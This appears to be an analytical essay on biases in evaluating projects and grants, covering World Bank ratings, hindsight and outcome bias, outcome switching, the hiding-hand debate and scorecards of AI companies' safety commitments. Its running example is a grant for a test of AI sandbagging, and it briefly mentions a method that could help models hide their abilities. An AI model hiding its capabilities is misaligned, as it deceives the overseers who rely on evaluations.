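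Earlier research had linked Security Council seats to World Bank lending, so it was reasonable to expect an effect here. Malik and Stone found no consistent political influence on the staff's ratings, though the one weak hint of it also involved the Council. Together, the two studies give some reason to suspect favouritism towards Council members, but little reason to think politics distorts ratings in general. In particular, countries closer to the United States did not get reliably better ratings.

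The Independent Evaluation Group did not choose projects for field assessment at random either. Kilby and Michaelowa found that, all else being equal, it selected projects that staff had rated satisfactory at a 48% higher rate than other projects. It was also more likely to select projects with poor completion reports, which is reasonable, and projects in countries popular with tourists, which is harder to justify. When Kilby and Michaelowa modelled this selection statistically, the Security Council effect hardly changed. That is reassuring about the estimate, but the assessed projects are still not a fair sample of everything the Bank financed.

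Their data also show why a count of downgrades is weak evidence of inflated self-evaluation. Field assessments changed 157 ratings from satisfactory to unsatisfactory and only 45 the other way, but far more projects had started out as satisfactory. The chance of a change was almost the same in both directions, at 14.6% for satisfactory projects and 15.4% for unsatisfactory ones, as would happen if the second evaluators disagreed at random about 15% of the time. The Australian study is better evidence because it had a comparison group.

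### Knowing how it ended

Even an evaluator with nothing to gain usually knows how the intervention turned out, and that knowledge biases judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by its result.

The classic experiments on hindsight are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 2003. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without being told which had happened. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, a different one for each group, so three of these groups were told something false.

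Students who were told an ending, whichever it was, rated it as more likely than students who weren't told one. In one version of the Gurka experiment, students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, compared with 57% among those told that the British had won. Those who didn't know the ending gave a Gurka victory a 21% chance, compared with 38% among those told that the Gurkas had won. Across all the accounts, estimates were an average of 10.8 percentage points higher among students told the outcome, and they were higher in all 24 comparisons.

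The ending also changed which facts seemed important. In another version of the experiment, students rated the importance of a detail in the account, that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated it 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who believed that the Gurkas had won. An evaluator reading the file of a failed project may similarly see warnings in what would have looked like routine problems before the failure.

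Learning what happened can be a good reason to revise an estimate, so Fischhoff asked a second set of students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They could not set the knowledge aside, and still gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than people who didn't know the ending did. A third set, asked to guess how students who didn't know the ending had answered, overestimated the figure those students gave the reported outcome by 8.7 points.

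FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 results and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a clear bias, with an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12 standard deviations. The other failure, Pinto (2024), has the same subject and its result is worded almost identically, so the two may be the same experiment.

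That leaves the size of the effect in this kind of task quite uncertain, but the bias itself has wider support. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports that later studies have found it in a wide variety of experimental and real settings. He is reviewing a field he founded, but the evidence doesn't come only from his original experiments.

For ex post evaluation, the main danger is probably in estimating the counterfactual. Suppose three developers adopted the sandbagging test, and an evaluator asks how likely they were to do so without the grant. Because they did adopt it, adoption may seem to have been inevitable, and the evaluator will then give the grant too little credit. If none had adopted it, the failure might seem to have been predictable and the funder careless. The experiments didn't test judgements of this kind, but they are similar to the ones that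 Fischhoff's students got wrong.

Telling evaluators to be careful is unlikely to help. Fischhoff's retrospective concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might help. A written record from the time is better still, because people misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen. Afterwards, when people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. So before paying a grant, a funder should ask its staff to write down how likely they think success is with and without the money.

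*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies of how students judged decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. The two versions of the case differ only in whether the patient survives. Across the studies, students rated the thinking behind such decisions as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when things turned out well.

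Yet the decision to operate was equally good in both versions. Without the operation, the man can expect to live another 10 years. With it, he has a 92% chance of living another 15 years and an 8% chance of dying in surgery, which averages 13.8 years. If a hundred doctors made this choice, about eight would lose their patient, even though all of them had chosen sensibly.

A bad decision can end well for the same reason. If the operation killed 60% of patients, patients would live an average of 0.4 × 15 = 6 years, four fewer than without surgery. A doctor who recommended it just to prolong life would be making a serious mistake, but 40 of every 100 patients would survive and might well be grateful.

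This result has held up better than the hindsight experiments, though on less evidence. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists only one replication, by Aiyer and colleagues (2023), which succeeded. They repeated the first of the five original studies with 692 people recruited online, compared with 20 participants in the original. Each person saw only one ending, and the two groups' ratings differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The ending influenced even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count when judging a decision.

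Participants in the original studies knew they had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had. Real evaluators rarely do, so the outcome can be legitimate evidence about the quality of the decision, though a single outcome is usually weak evidence. Suppose a good grantmaker picks projects that succeed 30% of the time and a poor one picks projects that succeed 15% of the time. An evaluator who starts with even odds should, after one failure, put the chance that the grantmaker is good at about 45%. Starting from the same even odds, six successes in 20 independent grants would raise the chance to about 81%. A funder can therefore learn something about its judgement from a whole portfolio, but should judge a single decision mainly by what its staff knew and how they reasoned.

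One way to keep the outcome from biasing reviewers is to give them only the file as it stood on the day of the decision. Neither Fischhoff nor Baron and Hershey tested this on professional evaluators. But people can't be swayed by an outcome they don't know, and Fischhoff measured hindsight bias by comparison with a group that hadn't been told the outcome.

### Choosing what to report

Independent reviewers can only judge the results they see, and a report can make a missed aim easy to overlook without saying anything false. Suppose the stated aim was for three developers to adopt the sandbagging test, and only one did. The final report could open with 4,000 downloads of the code, a prize for the paper and a well-attended workshop, and mention adoption on page 30.

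Outcome switching means reporting success on a measure other than the one named in advance. Medical researchers have studied it most closely, because a trial can measure dozens of things and some will look good by luck. If a drug does nothing and a trial tests 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can therefore make a useless drug appear to work without falsifying any data.

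For the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) examined all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes reported in each article with those the researchers had specified before the trial began, in a protocol or public registry. They accepted changes that the article disclosed, but still found discrepancies that they thought needed a letter of correction in 58 trials (87%). On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the ones meant to decide whether a treatment works, and 55% of the secondary ones. The articles also added an average of about five undeclared outcomes each.

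The team sent a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the most prestigious, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, published none.

COMPare counted discrepancies but did not measure bias. Some researchers may have had good reasons for their changes, and the audit did not establish how often the changes made a treatment look better. But the articles didn't disclose the changes, so readers couldn't tell whether they were justified or biased the results.

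Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined whether results changed once researchers had to name their outcomes in advance, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. They reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later, after registration had become standard.

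Outcome switching in the earlier trials could plausibly explain much of this large fall, but other things changed in the same period. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. Researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first, and standards for running and reporting trials became stricter. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a change in the use of placebo comparisons, which were about as common in both periods, and industry co-funding, which had no link with positive results. But every later trial in their sample had been registered and the earlier ones had not, so they couldn't separate the effect of registration from other differences between the two periods.

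Wood and Howes used ongoing projects to show how scores would have moved anyway. Kaplan and Irvin had no such comparison group, which could have been a set of large heart trials after 2000 that had not registered. Their study only compares results before and after, so its 49-point fall shouldn't be read as the effect of registration, even though it is much more striking than 0.42 on a six-point scale.

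COMPare also found that registration isn't enough, since many trial reports still departed from the registered outcomes. Someone has to compare the report with the original plan and publish the differences. For an AI safety grant, this might take an afternoon. The funder would publish the aim, the measure and the date of the check before paying the grant, and someone outside the project would later look up that measure first. The World Bank's reviewers do part of this when they take a project's objectives from the loan agreement. Such checks don't stop an author from writing only about successful projects, which critics say Hirschman did in his work on the hiding hand.

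The evidence for these remedies varies a great deal in strength.

| Source of bias | Direction | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff rate their own projects | Too favourable | Outside reviewers who can change scores and answer to a separate unit | Fairly strong: scores fell by 0.42 to 0.45 points (Wood and Howes) |
| Contractors or governments have a stake | Too favourable to projects they care about | Compare the overall rating with results on each objective | Can reveal possible inflation (Malik and Stone), but untested as a deterrent |
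| Hindsight | Outcomes look too predictable, so success gets too little credit and failure too much blame | Written forecasts before the start | Indirect: people misremember their predictions (Fischhoff) |
| Judging a decision by its result | Too kind after success, too harsh after failure | Reviewers who don't know the result | Indirect: the result alone changes ratings (Baron and Hershey) |
| Outcome switching | Usually too favourable | Outcomes registered in advance, then checked by an outsider | Suggestive: positive trials fell from 57% to 8%, but other things changed too (Kaplan and Irvin) |

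## Comparing forecasts with outcomes and the hiding-hand dispute

Large projects usually start with a forecast of what they will cost and how many people will use them. Comparing that forecast with what happened takes less judgement than rating a project from 1 to 6. But a project that cost more and delivered less than forecast may still have been worth doing, and may have brought benefits nobody planned.

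The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967) that bad forecasts can be fortunate, because planners who knew what lay ahead would have turned down some projects that ended well. Researchers still disagree about whether he was right, largely because they define success differently.

### Hirschman's argument

His main example was the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which opened in 1953 to make pulp from the region's bamboo forests. This bamboo supplied about 85% of the mill's raw material, but it flowers only once every 50 to 70 years and then dies. By the mill's seventh year it had flowered and died, and the mill had to find a new raw material. The dead stems fell apart on their way down the river, and new shoots would take years to grow. The managers imported expensive pulp for a while. They also collected bamboo from villages across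 East Pakistan, cut other timber, and started research into fast-growing plants that might replace some of the bamboo.

The planners had badly overestimated the supply of bamboo, but they had also overlooked the alternatives. Hirschman asked whether such errors might regularly offset each other, and his answer has roughly five steps:

1. People underestimate their own creativity, because they can't plan on a solution that nobody has thought of yet.
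2. They therefore avoid tasks that clearly require creative solutions.
3. They also underestimate how difficult many tasks will be, so they start some that they would otherwise have refused.
4. By the time the difficulties appear, they have spent so much money and prestige that they try hard to overcome them.
5. In some cases, their solutions rescue the project and make it especially valuable.

He called this the hiding hand, after Adam Smith's invisible hand, because something seems to hide the difficulties from planners for their own good.

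Suppose a mill would bring benefits of $100 million and cost $70 million if nothing went wrong. Problems will take away $60 million, but the managers' solutions will win back $50 million, which leaves a gain of $20 million. A planner who foresees neither the problems nor the solutions expects a gain of $30 million and builds the mill. A planner who foresees only the problems knows more but makes the worse decision, because he expects a loss of $30 million and doesn't build it.

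But if the solutions recover only $10 million, the mill loses $20 million and the second planner was right. We can't tell from the five steps which case is more common.

Hirschman supported the third step by describing how promoters make projects look easy. One technique was to present a project as a copy of one that had worked elsewhere. For years, promoters of river valley schemes from Brazil to Iran compared their projects to the Tennessee Valley Authority in the United States, although the valleys had little in common.

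For the fourth step, Hirschman compared two British colonial projects in East Africa that both ran into financial trouble. The Groundnut Scheme's managers gave up after a few years. The Owen Falls power station in Uganda survived, partly because the electricity board built lines to reach new customers. He wrote that the station's survival did not vindicate the decision to build it, and that an evaluator might still have to give the project a poor mark.

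### Eleven projects and a preference for success

The evidence came from 11 projects that the World Bank had financed, including highways in Ecuador, a railway in Nigeria and irrigation in Thailand. In *Development Projects Observed*, his book of the same year, Hirschman explained that he chose projects with a long history, if possible including several years of operation, from different sectors and regions. He visited each one for two to five weeks. He acknowledged that the sample was small and that his chapter on the hiding hand was more speculative than the rest. He made no detailed comparison of forecasts with results, so readers can't count how many of the 11 projects fit the principle.

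Requiring a long history probably tilted the sample towards success, since it would tend to exclude projects that collapsed early, like the Groundnut Scheme. In his 2016 paper *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Bent Flyvbjerg makes the more serious charge that Hirschman deliberately looked for successes and didn't tell his readers.

Flyvbjerg relies on private papers studied by Hirschman's biographer, Jeremy Adelman. Hirschman's colleague Walter Salant had complained that Hirschman covered only cases in which people underestimated both the difficulties and their ability to solve them. Hirschman privately agreed, and said he had wanted "to emphasize unexpected successes". His field notes also show that many of the project managers he interviewed thought their projects had failed. Almost 30 years later, in a new preface to the book, he admitted to a "hidden agenda" of celebrating development.

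Choosing cases by their success makes it very hard to learn what caused the success. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, give the example of a researcher who studies successful entrepreneurs and finds that most are very optimistic. Suppose 900 of 1,000 entrepreneurs are optimists, and optimists and others both succeed 10% of the time. The researcher will find 90 optimists among 100 successes, even though optimism made no difference. Similarly, planners who failed to foresee difficulties might be just as common among failed projects as among successful ones.

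The paper mill also shows the risk of judging too early. When Hirschman wrote, the search for a replacement for bamboo had got only as far as permission for an experimental plantation of six square miles, and he said only that the crisis might eventually give the mill more varied raw materials. The mill later failed. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) quotes one of his own critics calling it "a disastrous development failure", and says that several other projects that Hirschman had counted as successes also failed soon after Hirschman finished his study.

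### Flyvbjerg's test

A badly chosen sample can still lead to a correct idea, so none of this proves the principle wrong. Flyvbjerg therefore tested the hiding hand against a rival explanation, the planning fallacy, on a much larger set of projects.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy." Roger Buehler, another psychologist, defined it on the Freakonomics podcast as underestimating how long a project will take despite knowing that similar projects have taken longer. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein extend the idea to costs and benefits, which brings it close to optimism bias, the tendency to expect lower costs and larger benefits than actually occur.

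The hiding hand and the planning fallacy both imply that projects will cost more than planned. As Flyvbjerg interprets them, they differ on benefits, which should exceed their forecast by even more than costs do if the hiding hand is typical, but fall short if the planning fallacy is typical.

Some planners also make wrong forecasts on purpose. When a San Francisco transport terminal went about $300 million over budget, the city's former mayor Willie Brown wrote that everyone had always known the estimate was too low, and that "the first budget is really just a down payment". Flyvbjerg quotes this as the essence of the hiding hand, but Hirschman's planners don't know the true cost, so what Brown describes is closer to deception.

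Flyvbjerg's data cover 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries, from 1927 to 2013. He measured cost as construction cost adjusted for inflation, and benefit as how much people used the project in its first year, such as the number of passengers on a railway or the amount of electricity from a dam. He divided each figure by the forecast at the time of the decision to build, so 1.40 means 40% above forecast. Most projects had data on either cost or benefit but not both, so the main results come from samples of very different sizes.

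| Result | Value | Projects with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Average construction cost, as a share of forecast | 1.39 | 1,603 |
| Average first-year use, as a share of forecast | 0.90 | 786 |
| Average cost of rail projects | 1.40 | 264 |
| Average ridership of rail projects | 0.66 | 74 |
| Projects where use did not beat its forecast by more than cost did | About 80% | 327 |

Only 327 of the 2,062 projects had data on both cost and use. The 80% must come from those, because the comparison requires both. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein say so explicitly in their draft, where the figure is 78%. But when Flyvbjerg later answered his critics, he attributed the 80% to all 2,062 projects, which makes the sample seem more than six times as large as it is.

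The smaller sample is still big enough to rule out chance. If the 327 projects were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, but they weren't. Flyvbjerg used whatever projects had data, and rejected about a quarter of the cost data and half of the benefit data as too poor. He argues that badly run projects are less likely to release their figures, so results across all projects are probably worse. That is plausible, though nobody can check it for the missing projects.

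A project could fall into the 80% by going over budget or by attracting fewer users than forecast, without doing both. For example, the 80% would include a project that cost 10% more than forecast and attracted 5% more users, and one that came in 5% under budget with 10% fewer users. The averages suggest that many projects had both problems, but the 80% doesn't show how many.

Flyvbjerg defends using the first year to measure benefit against the objection that this seems unfair to projects that take time to attract users. He argues that projects with a poor first year tend to do poorly later too. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France opened, its trains carried only 45% of the passengers forecast for the opening year. This defence is reasonable for transport but weaker for projects like the irrigation scheme in Peru that Hirschman described. Its unexpected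 benefit was a new way of dividing land into family farms, which first-year water use would not reveal.

Flyvbjerg also tested Hirschman's claim that people learn to handle risk through the hiding hand. He reasoned that forecasts should then improve over time. Cost overruns showed no trend across 1,271 projects, and benefits fell further below forecast by about 0.5% a year across 625 projects, but cost overruns shrank among the 327 projects with data on both costs and benefits. These trends aren't a good test of learning, because they compare different planners in different countries, whereas Hirschman was describing how the same people gain confidence from one project to the next.

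The test also depends on how we read Hirschman. Flyvbjerg relies heavily on a sentence in the book where Hirschman wrote that people "typically" take on new tasks because the tasks look easier than they are. Flyvbjerg takes this to mean that the hiding hand applies to most projects, but the sentence is about why people start, not how often they succeed. In the magazine article, Hirschman wrote that people who get stuck with unexpected difficulties "sometimes even succeed", which is a much weaker claim. He also suggested that he had found "a general principle of action", so he is partly to blame for the stronger reading.

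### What the critics measured instead

Three replies appeared in the same journal in 2018. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, argues that the method of testing is at fault, not the principle, which describes an unconscious tendency among project managers. Adelman and Sunstein had argued similarly in comments on Flyvbjerg's paper that Hirschman described something that can happen and did not claim that it happens everywhere.

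On that reading, no count of projects could refute the hiding hand, but the idea also gives planners no reason to expect the next troubled project to recover. Anyone who uses it to justify starting a project with a doubtful budget needs to know how often projects recover, and can't learn that from a few good stories.

Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, accepts that Hirschman had too little evidence but objects to the narrow range of benefits that Flyvbjerg counted. A project can change the economy around it in ways that counting its users doesn't capture. Flyvbjerg answers with the economist Roger Vickerman's review of transport projects, which found that wider effects, where they exist, typically add 10% to 20% to benefits. They can also be negative for some regions. Adding 20% to the average rail benefits would raise them only from 0.66 to 0.79 of the forecast, still far below the 1.40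 for costs. This is a strong answer for railways, but it applies less to projects that might change a country's institutions, which interested Hirschman more.

The most detailed reply is Ika's *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (2018), in which he calls Flyvbjerg's version of the hiding hand a straw man. He finds it ironic to refute the idea with cost-benefit analysis, since Hirschman developed the hiding hand as an alternative to that way of thinking. In his view, the hiding hand applies when a project is badly managed, for example by running late or over budget, but still succeeds, while the planning fallacy applies when both the management and the project fail.

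Ika surveyed World Bank project supervisors about 161 projects. About 21 of the projects (13%) fitted the hiding hand and about 5 (3.1%) fitted the planning fallacy. Ika concludes that the hiding hand prevails. That is true among the badly managed projects, but 13% is too small a share to make the hiding hand typical of projects in general.

Flyvbjerg raises two main objections. Supervisors rated projects from memory, and people tend to remember results as better than they were. Ika also counted ratings of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, which favours success even if people answer at random.

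The objection about memory is serious. By Ika's figures, the supervisors considered about 84% of the projects well managed, which is surprisingly high if cost overruns are as common as other research suggests. The Australian study of aid appraisals found that staff tend to rate their own projects generously.

The objection about the scale is correct, but the scale explains little of the result. If supervisors had picked both ratings at random, we would expect about 24% of projects (3/7 × 4/7) to fit the hiding hand and about 18% (3/7 × 3/7) to fit the planning fallacy. That ratio is 1.3 to 1, while Ika found about 4 to 1. Flyvbjerg's claim that the result is purely an artefact of the method is therefore too strong.

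Flyvbjerg also says that his figures already include problem-solving, because it lowers costs or raises benefits. They do include its overall effect, but a project whose managers solve a crisis and bring usage back up to the forecast looks the same in his data as one that never had a crisis.

### The hydropower projects

Dams are another useful case because some have estimates of their full economic value from both before and after construction. *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) studies 43 dams completed between 1977 and 2015. It measures their benefits as the money saved over 40 years of operation by not building and running fossil fuel plants to produce the same electricity.

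They first repeated Flyvbjerg's comparison of averages and got the opposite result. Costs averaged 1.52 times the forecast and benefits 1.89 times, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

They then adapted Ika's categories, using net present value, which is total benefits minus total costs, with later ones discounted. When a dam's costs exceeded the forecast by more than 10%, they called the hiding hand benevolent if the dam's net present value was positive and malevolent if it was negative. The 14 benevolent cases (33% of the dams) gained a total of $11.259 billion, and the 9 malevolent cases (21%) lost $2.335 billion.

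This is good evidence that going over budget doesn't make a dam a failure. For example, the Chukha dam in Bhutan cost 159% more than forecast and was still worth more than it cost (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins).

However, the $11.259 billion is the whole net value of the 14 dams, so we can't credit all of it to the hiding hand. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins attribute it to the ingenuity of project managers but didn't examine what the managers did. Because they valued electricity by the cost of fossil fuel, a rise in fuel prices would also make a dam more valuable, even if no one had solved a problem. They also left out irrigation, flood control and lower carbon emissions, so some gains may be missing.

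The dams in the sample may also be better than average. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins could use only dams with enough data, and they acknowledge that the World Bank assesses its projects more carefully than many other lenders do. They conclude that planners can sometimes go ahead with a promising dam before measuring every risk. That may be reasonable where electricity is scarce, but it could be disastrous for a government that assesses its projects poorly.

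Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins also cite a study of 2,800 World Bank projects by Ika and Feeny (2022), which found optimism bias in about 60% of them and estimated that the bias lowered the likelihood of satisfactory performance by 17% to 20%. They infer from these figures that at least 40% of the optimistic projects were satisfactory. This doesn't follow, because a fall in the chance of success is not a failure rate. If the fall was 20 percentage points, 60% of the optimistic projects would be satisfactory if 80% of the others were, but only 30% would be if 50% of the others were. In either case, Ika and Feeny's result suggests that optimism usually hurts performance.

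### One railway, two verdicts

Flyvbjerg, Ika and the later hydropower study used the same terms for different things. Flyvbjerg's results and Ika's could therefore both be true, although Flyvbjerg writes that "both results cannot be true".

| Study | Counts as the benevolent hiding hand | Counts as malevolent, or the planning fallacy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg, 327 infrastructure projects | First-year use beat its forecast by more than cost did | Every other project | About 20% against 80% |
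| Ika, 161 World Bank projects | Poor management, successful project | Poor management, failed project | 13% against 3% |
| Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 43 World Bank dams | More than 10% over budget, positive net value | More than 10% over budget, negative net value | 33% against 21% |

Suppose planners expect a railway to cost $1 billion and bring benefits of $2.5 billion. It performs like the average rail project in Flyvbjerg's data, so it costs $1.4 billion and brings benefits of $1.65 billion. Flyvbjerg would count it as evidence against the hiding hand, because it cost more and brought smaller benefits than forecast. Under the rule for dams, it would count as evidence for the hiding hand, because it went over budget and still made a net gain of $250 million.

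It would be a poor example of what Hirschman had in mind, though, because the planners' ignorance of the true cost made no difference to their decision. If they had known the cost at the start, they would have compared $1.4 billion with expected benefits of $2.5 billion and built the railway anyway.

Testing Hirschman's argument properly would mean finding projects that planners would have rejected had they known the difficulties, then counting how many succeeded. None of these studies did that. Whether planners would have rejected a project is another counterfactual question, and final costs and benefits alone can't answer it. Records from the time might, for example if they show the highest cost at which a ministry was willing to build.

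Flyvbjerg and Ika agree that the hiding hand sometimes occurs and that it would be useful to learn when. Flyvbjerg's data are better evidence that a planner should expect higher costs and fewer users than forecast, while the data on dams better support the view that a project can disappoint in one of these ways and still be worthwhile.

### When a bad forecast means a bad project

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues often infer from inaccurate forecasts that the projects wasted money. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) concludes that errors of this size seriously distort how governments allocate resources. *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* (Välilä, 2024) examines whether the data support that conclusion. Välilä works at the European Investment Bank, which may give him some sympathy for large projects, but his main argument is arithmetical.

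A project is worthwhile if its benefits exceed its costs, that is, if its benefit-cost ratio is above 1. Flyvbjerg's published results show how far costs and use differed from their forecasts, but not how large the benefits were. We can therefore estimate how much the ratio fell, but not where it ended up:

actual ratio = planned ratio × (actual use ÷ forecast use) ÷ (actual cost ÷ forecast cost)

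For rail, the last two terms give 0.66 ÷ 1.40, or about 0.47, so the average project delivered a little less than half of its planned ratio. Whether a railway with that forecast error was still worth building depends on the ratio planners expected. If they had expected 2.5, the actual ratio would be about 1.18, and the benefits would still exceed the costs. If they had expected 2.0, it would be about 0.94, and the costs would exceed the benefits.

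The same calculation shows how large a safety margin each type of project would have needed.

| Type of project | Cost, as a share of forecast | First-year use, as a share of forecast | Planned ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 2.12 |
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 2.20 |
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 | 0.42 | 3.36 |

These figures are rough because the cost and use averages come from different sets of projects, and bus rapid transit has only six projects with cost data and four with data on use. Still, they suggest that describing all infrastructure in the same way is misleading. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein say planners typically overestimate the benefit-cost ratio by 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project. By the calculation above, the overestimate is only 29% for roads, which make up more than half of the projects with cost data,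 and is also below 50% for bridges, buildings and power plants.

Even the formula holds only under seven strict conditions, which Välilä lists: (1) the project costs nothing to run or maintain; (2) it has no effects outside the market, such as pollution; (3) market prices reflect the true value to society; (4) benefits to users are proportional to use; (5) planners misjudged those benefits by the same percentage as they misjudged use; (6) use stays at its first-year level or grows just fast enough to offset discounting; and (7) the project brings no wider benefits.

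Real projects break most of these conditions. Running costs make a railway less worthwhile than the formula indicates, while growing ridership makes it more worthwhile. If ridership averages 80% of the forecast over the railway's life, instead of 66%, the planned ratio of 2.0 becomes 2.0 × 0.80 ÷ 1.40, or about 1.14, so the railway is worthwhile even though it first looked like a mistake.

Välilä also ran simulations with Flyvbjerg's average errors, and 87.5% of them produced a positive net value, compared with 51% for bus rapid transit, the worst project type. This is limited evidence that most large projects are good for society, because the result depends heavily on his assumptions. He left out running costs and assumed that planners expected first-year benefits worth 10% to 50% of the construction cost, that projects would run for 25 years, and that the discount rate was between 4% and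 10%. A project in the middle of those ranges has a planned benefit-cost ratio of about 3.5, so its benefits would still be well above its costs if that ratio fell by half.

Välilä's results would have looked better if he had used the weighted average errors in Flyvbjerg's table, which are 1.39 for cost and 0.90 for use. He used 1.43 and 0.83, which he describes as weighted averages, but in the table they are the unweighted ones, which give six bus projects as much influence as 869 roads.

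Välilä's simulations show convincingly that society can gain from projects despite large forecast errors. He doesn't claim to know how many of the projects were worthwhile. Flyvbjerg's data show that projects cost more and were used less than expected, but to show that they were a waste, he would need to know what their benefits were worth.

### Recording missed aims and unplanned benefits

The World Bank's completion ratings have a similar problem, because a project can miss an ambitious target and still do more good than one that met an easy target. An evaluator can reduce the problem by asking planners, before the project starts, for the result they expect and the smallest result that would justify the cost. The sandbagging grant's funder expected three developers to adopt the test. It might also have written down that one extra adoption would be worth £500,000. If the grant caused only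 one extra adoption, the evaluator could then report that it missed its aim but was worth the money by the funder's own standard.

Unplanned benefits need a separate entry. If no developer adopts the test, the researchers' data might still help another team discover a flaw in a widely used safety evaluation. That discovery could be more valuable than achieving the original aim, and it belongs in the record. But a funder deciding whether to pay for more tests of this kind also needs to know that no developer adopted this one.

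Looking for unplanned benefits only in failed projects can overstate how many projects succeeded. Suppose a funder has 20 finished grants, of which 12 met their aims and 8 did not. Its staff search the 8 failures for unplanned benefits, find some in 5 of them, and report that 17 of the 20 grants succeeded. If they had searched all 20, they might have found similar benefits in 7 of the 12 successful grants, which is about the same rate. Most grants would then produce such benefits whether or not they met their aims, so the benefits would not be a reason to count 5 of the failures as successes.

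Unplanned benefits should count in a comparison only if someone looked for them in every project, with the same effort and over the same period. The search should also cover unplanned harms, such as a published method that helps models hide their abilities. Hirschman was right that a project's most important result may be one that nobody foresaw, but we can't estimate from his 11 projects how often that happens, because he went looking for unplanned benefits.

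## Scorecards of AI companies' commitments

AI companies' safety promises rarely include numbers that an evaluator could compare with the result, as railway planners' forecasts of costs and passengers do. In 2023, for example, leading companies promised the White House that they would advance AI safety research and protect children, without saying how much research or protection would be enough.

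A commitment scorecard turns each promise into indicators, often yes-or-no questions, and checks them against evidence of what the company did. Several organisations now publish scorecards or similar ratings of the leading AI companies. The results are less precise than they look because they depend heavily on what the scorers chose to count. Meta, for example, has received 67% on one and 5% on another.

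### From eight promises to 480 judgements

The White House obtained the same eight commitments from 16 companies. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models for dangerous abilities, known as red-teaming
2. share information about risks with governments and each other
3. protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
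4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. mark AI-generated audio and images
6. report publicly on what their models can and can't do
7. study risks to society
8. use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split each commitment into two to seven yes-or-no indicators, using excerpts from the original text. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. There were 30 indicators in total, which meant 480 judgements for the 16 companies.

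For each judgement, they searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of them separately gave a 1 if the documents showed that the company had met the indicator and a 0 if not, with a source and a quotation to support each score. The whole team then discussed any disagreements. They published all 480 scores with their reasons, so a company or a critic can dispute any of them.

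The two scorers initially agreed on 363 judgements (75.6%), which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. About half of the final scores were 1, and two people guessing at random in that proportion would agree about half the time, so the agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds. The scorers disagreed on the other 117 judgements, or about seven indicators per company, so a gap of one or two indicators between companies means little.

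OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13% (4 of 30), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 52% according to the text of the longer version, or 53% when calculated from the table of individual scores. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies at zero.

That last result is inconsistent with the table of individual scores, in which the software company Palantir meets all three indicators for model weights. This leaves ten companies at zero and raises the average to 22.9%. The conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its text. Performance was poor either way, but each commitment has so few indicators that one company's scores can noticeably change the result.

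The ranking also depends on the weights. Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as rewards for reporting flaws, which has two. Under this weighting, Google scores 77% and Microsoft 73%. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, Microsoft would lead Google by 74% to 72%.

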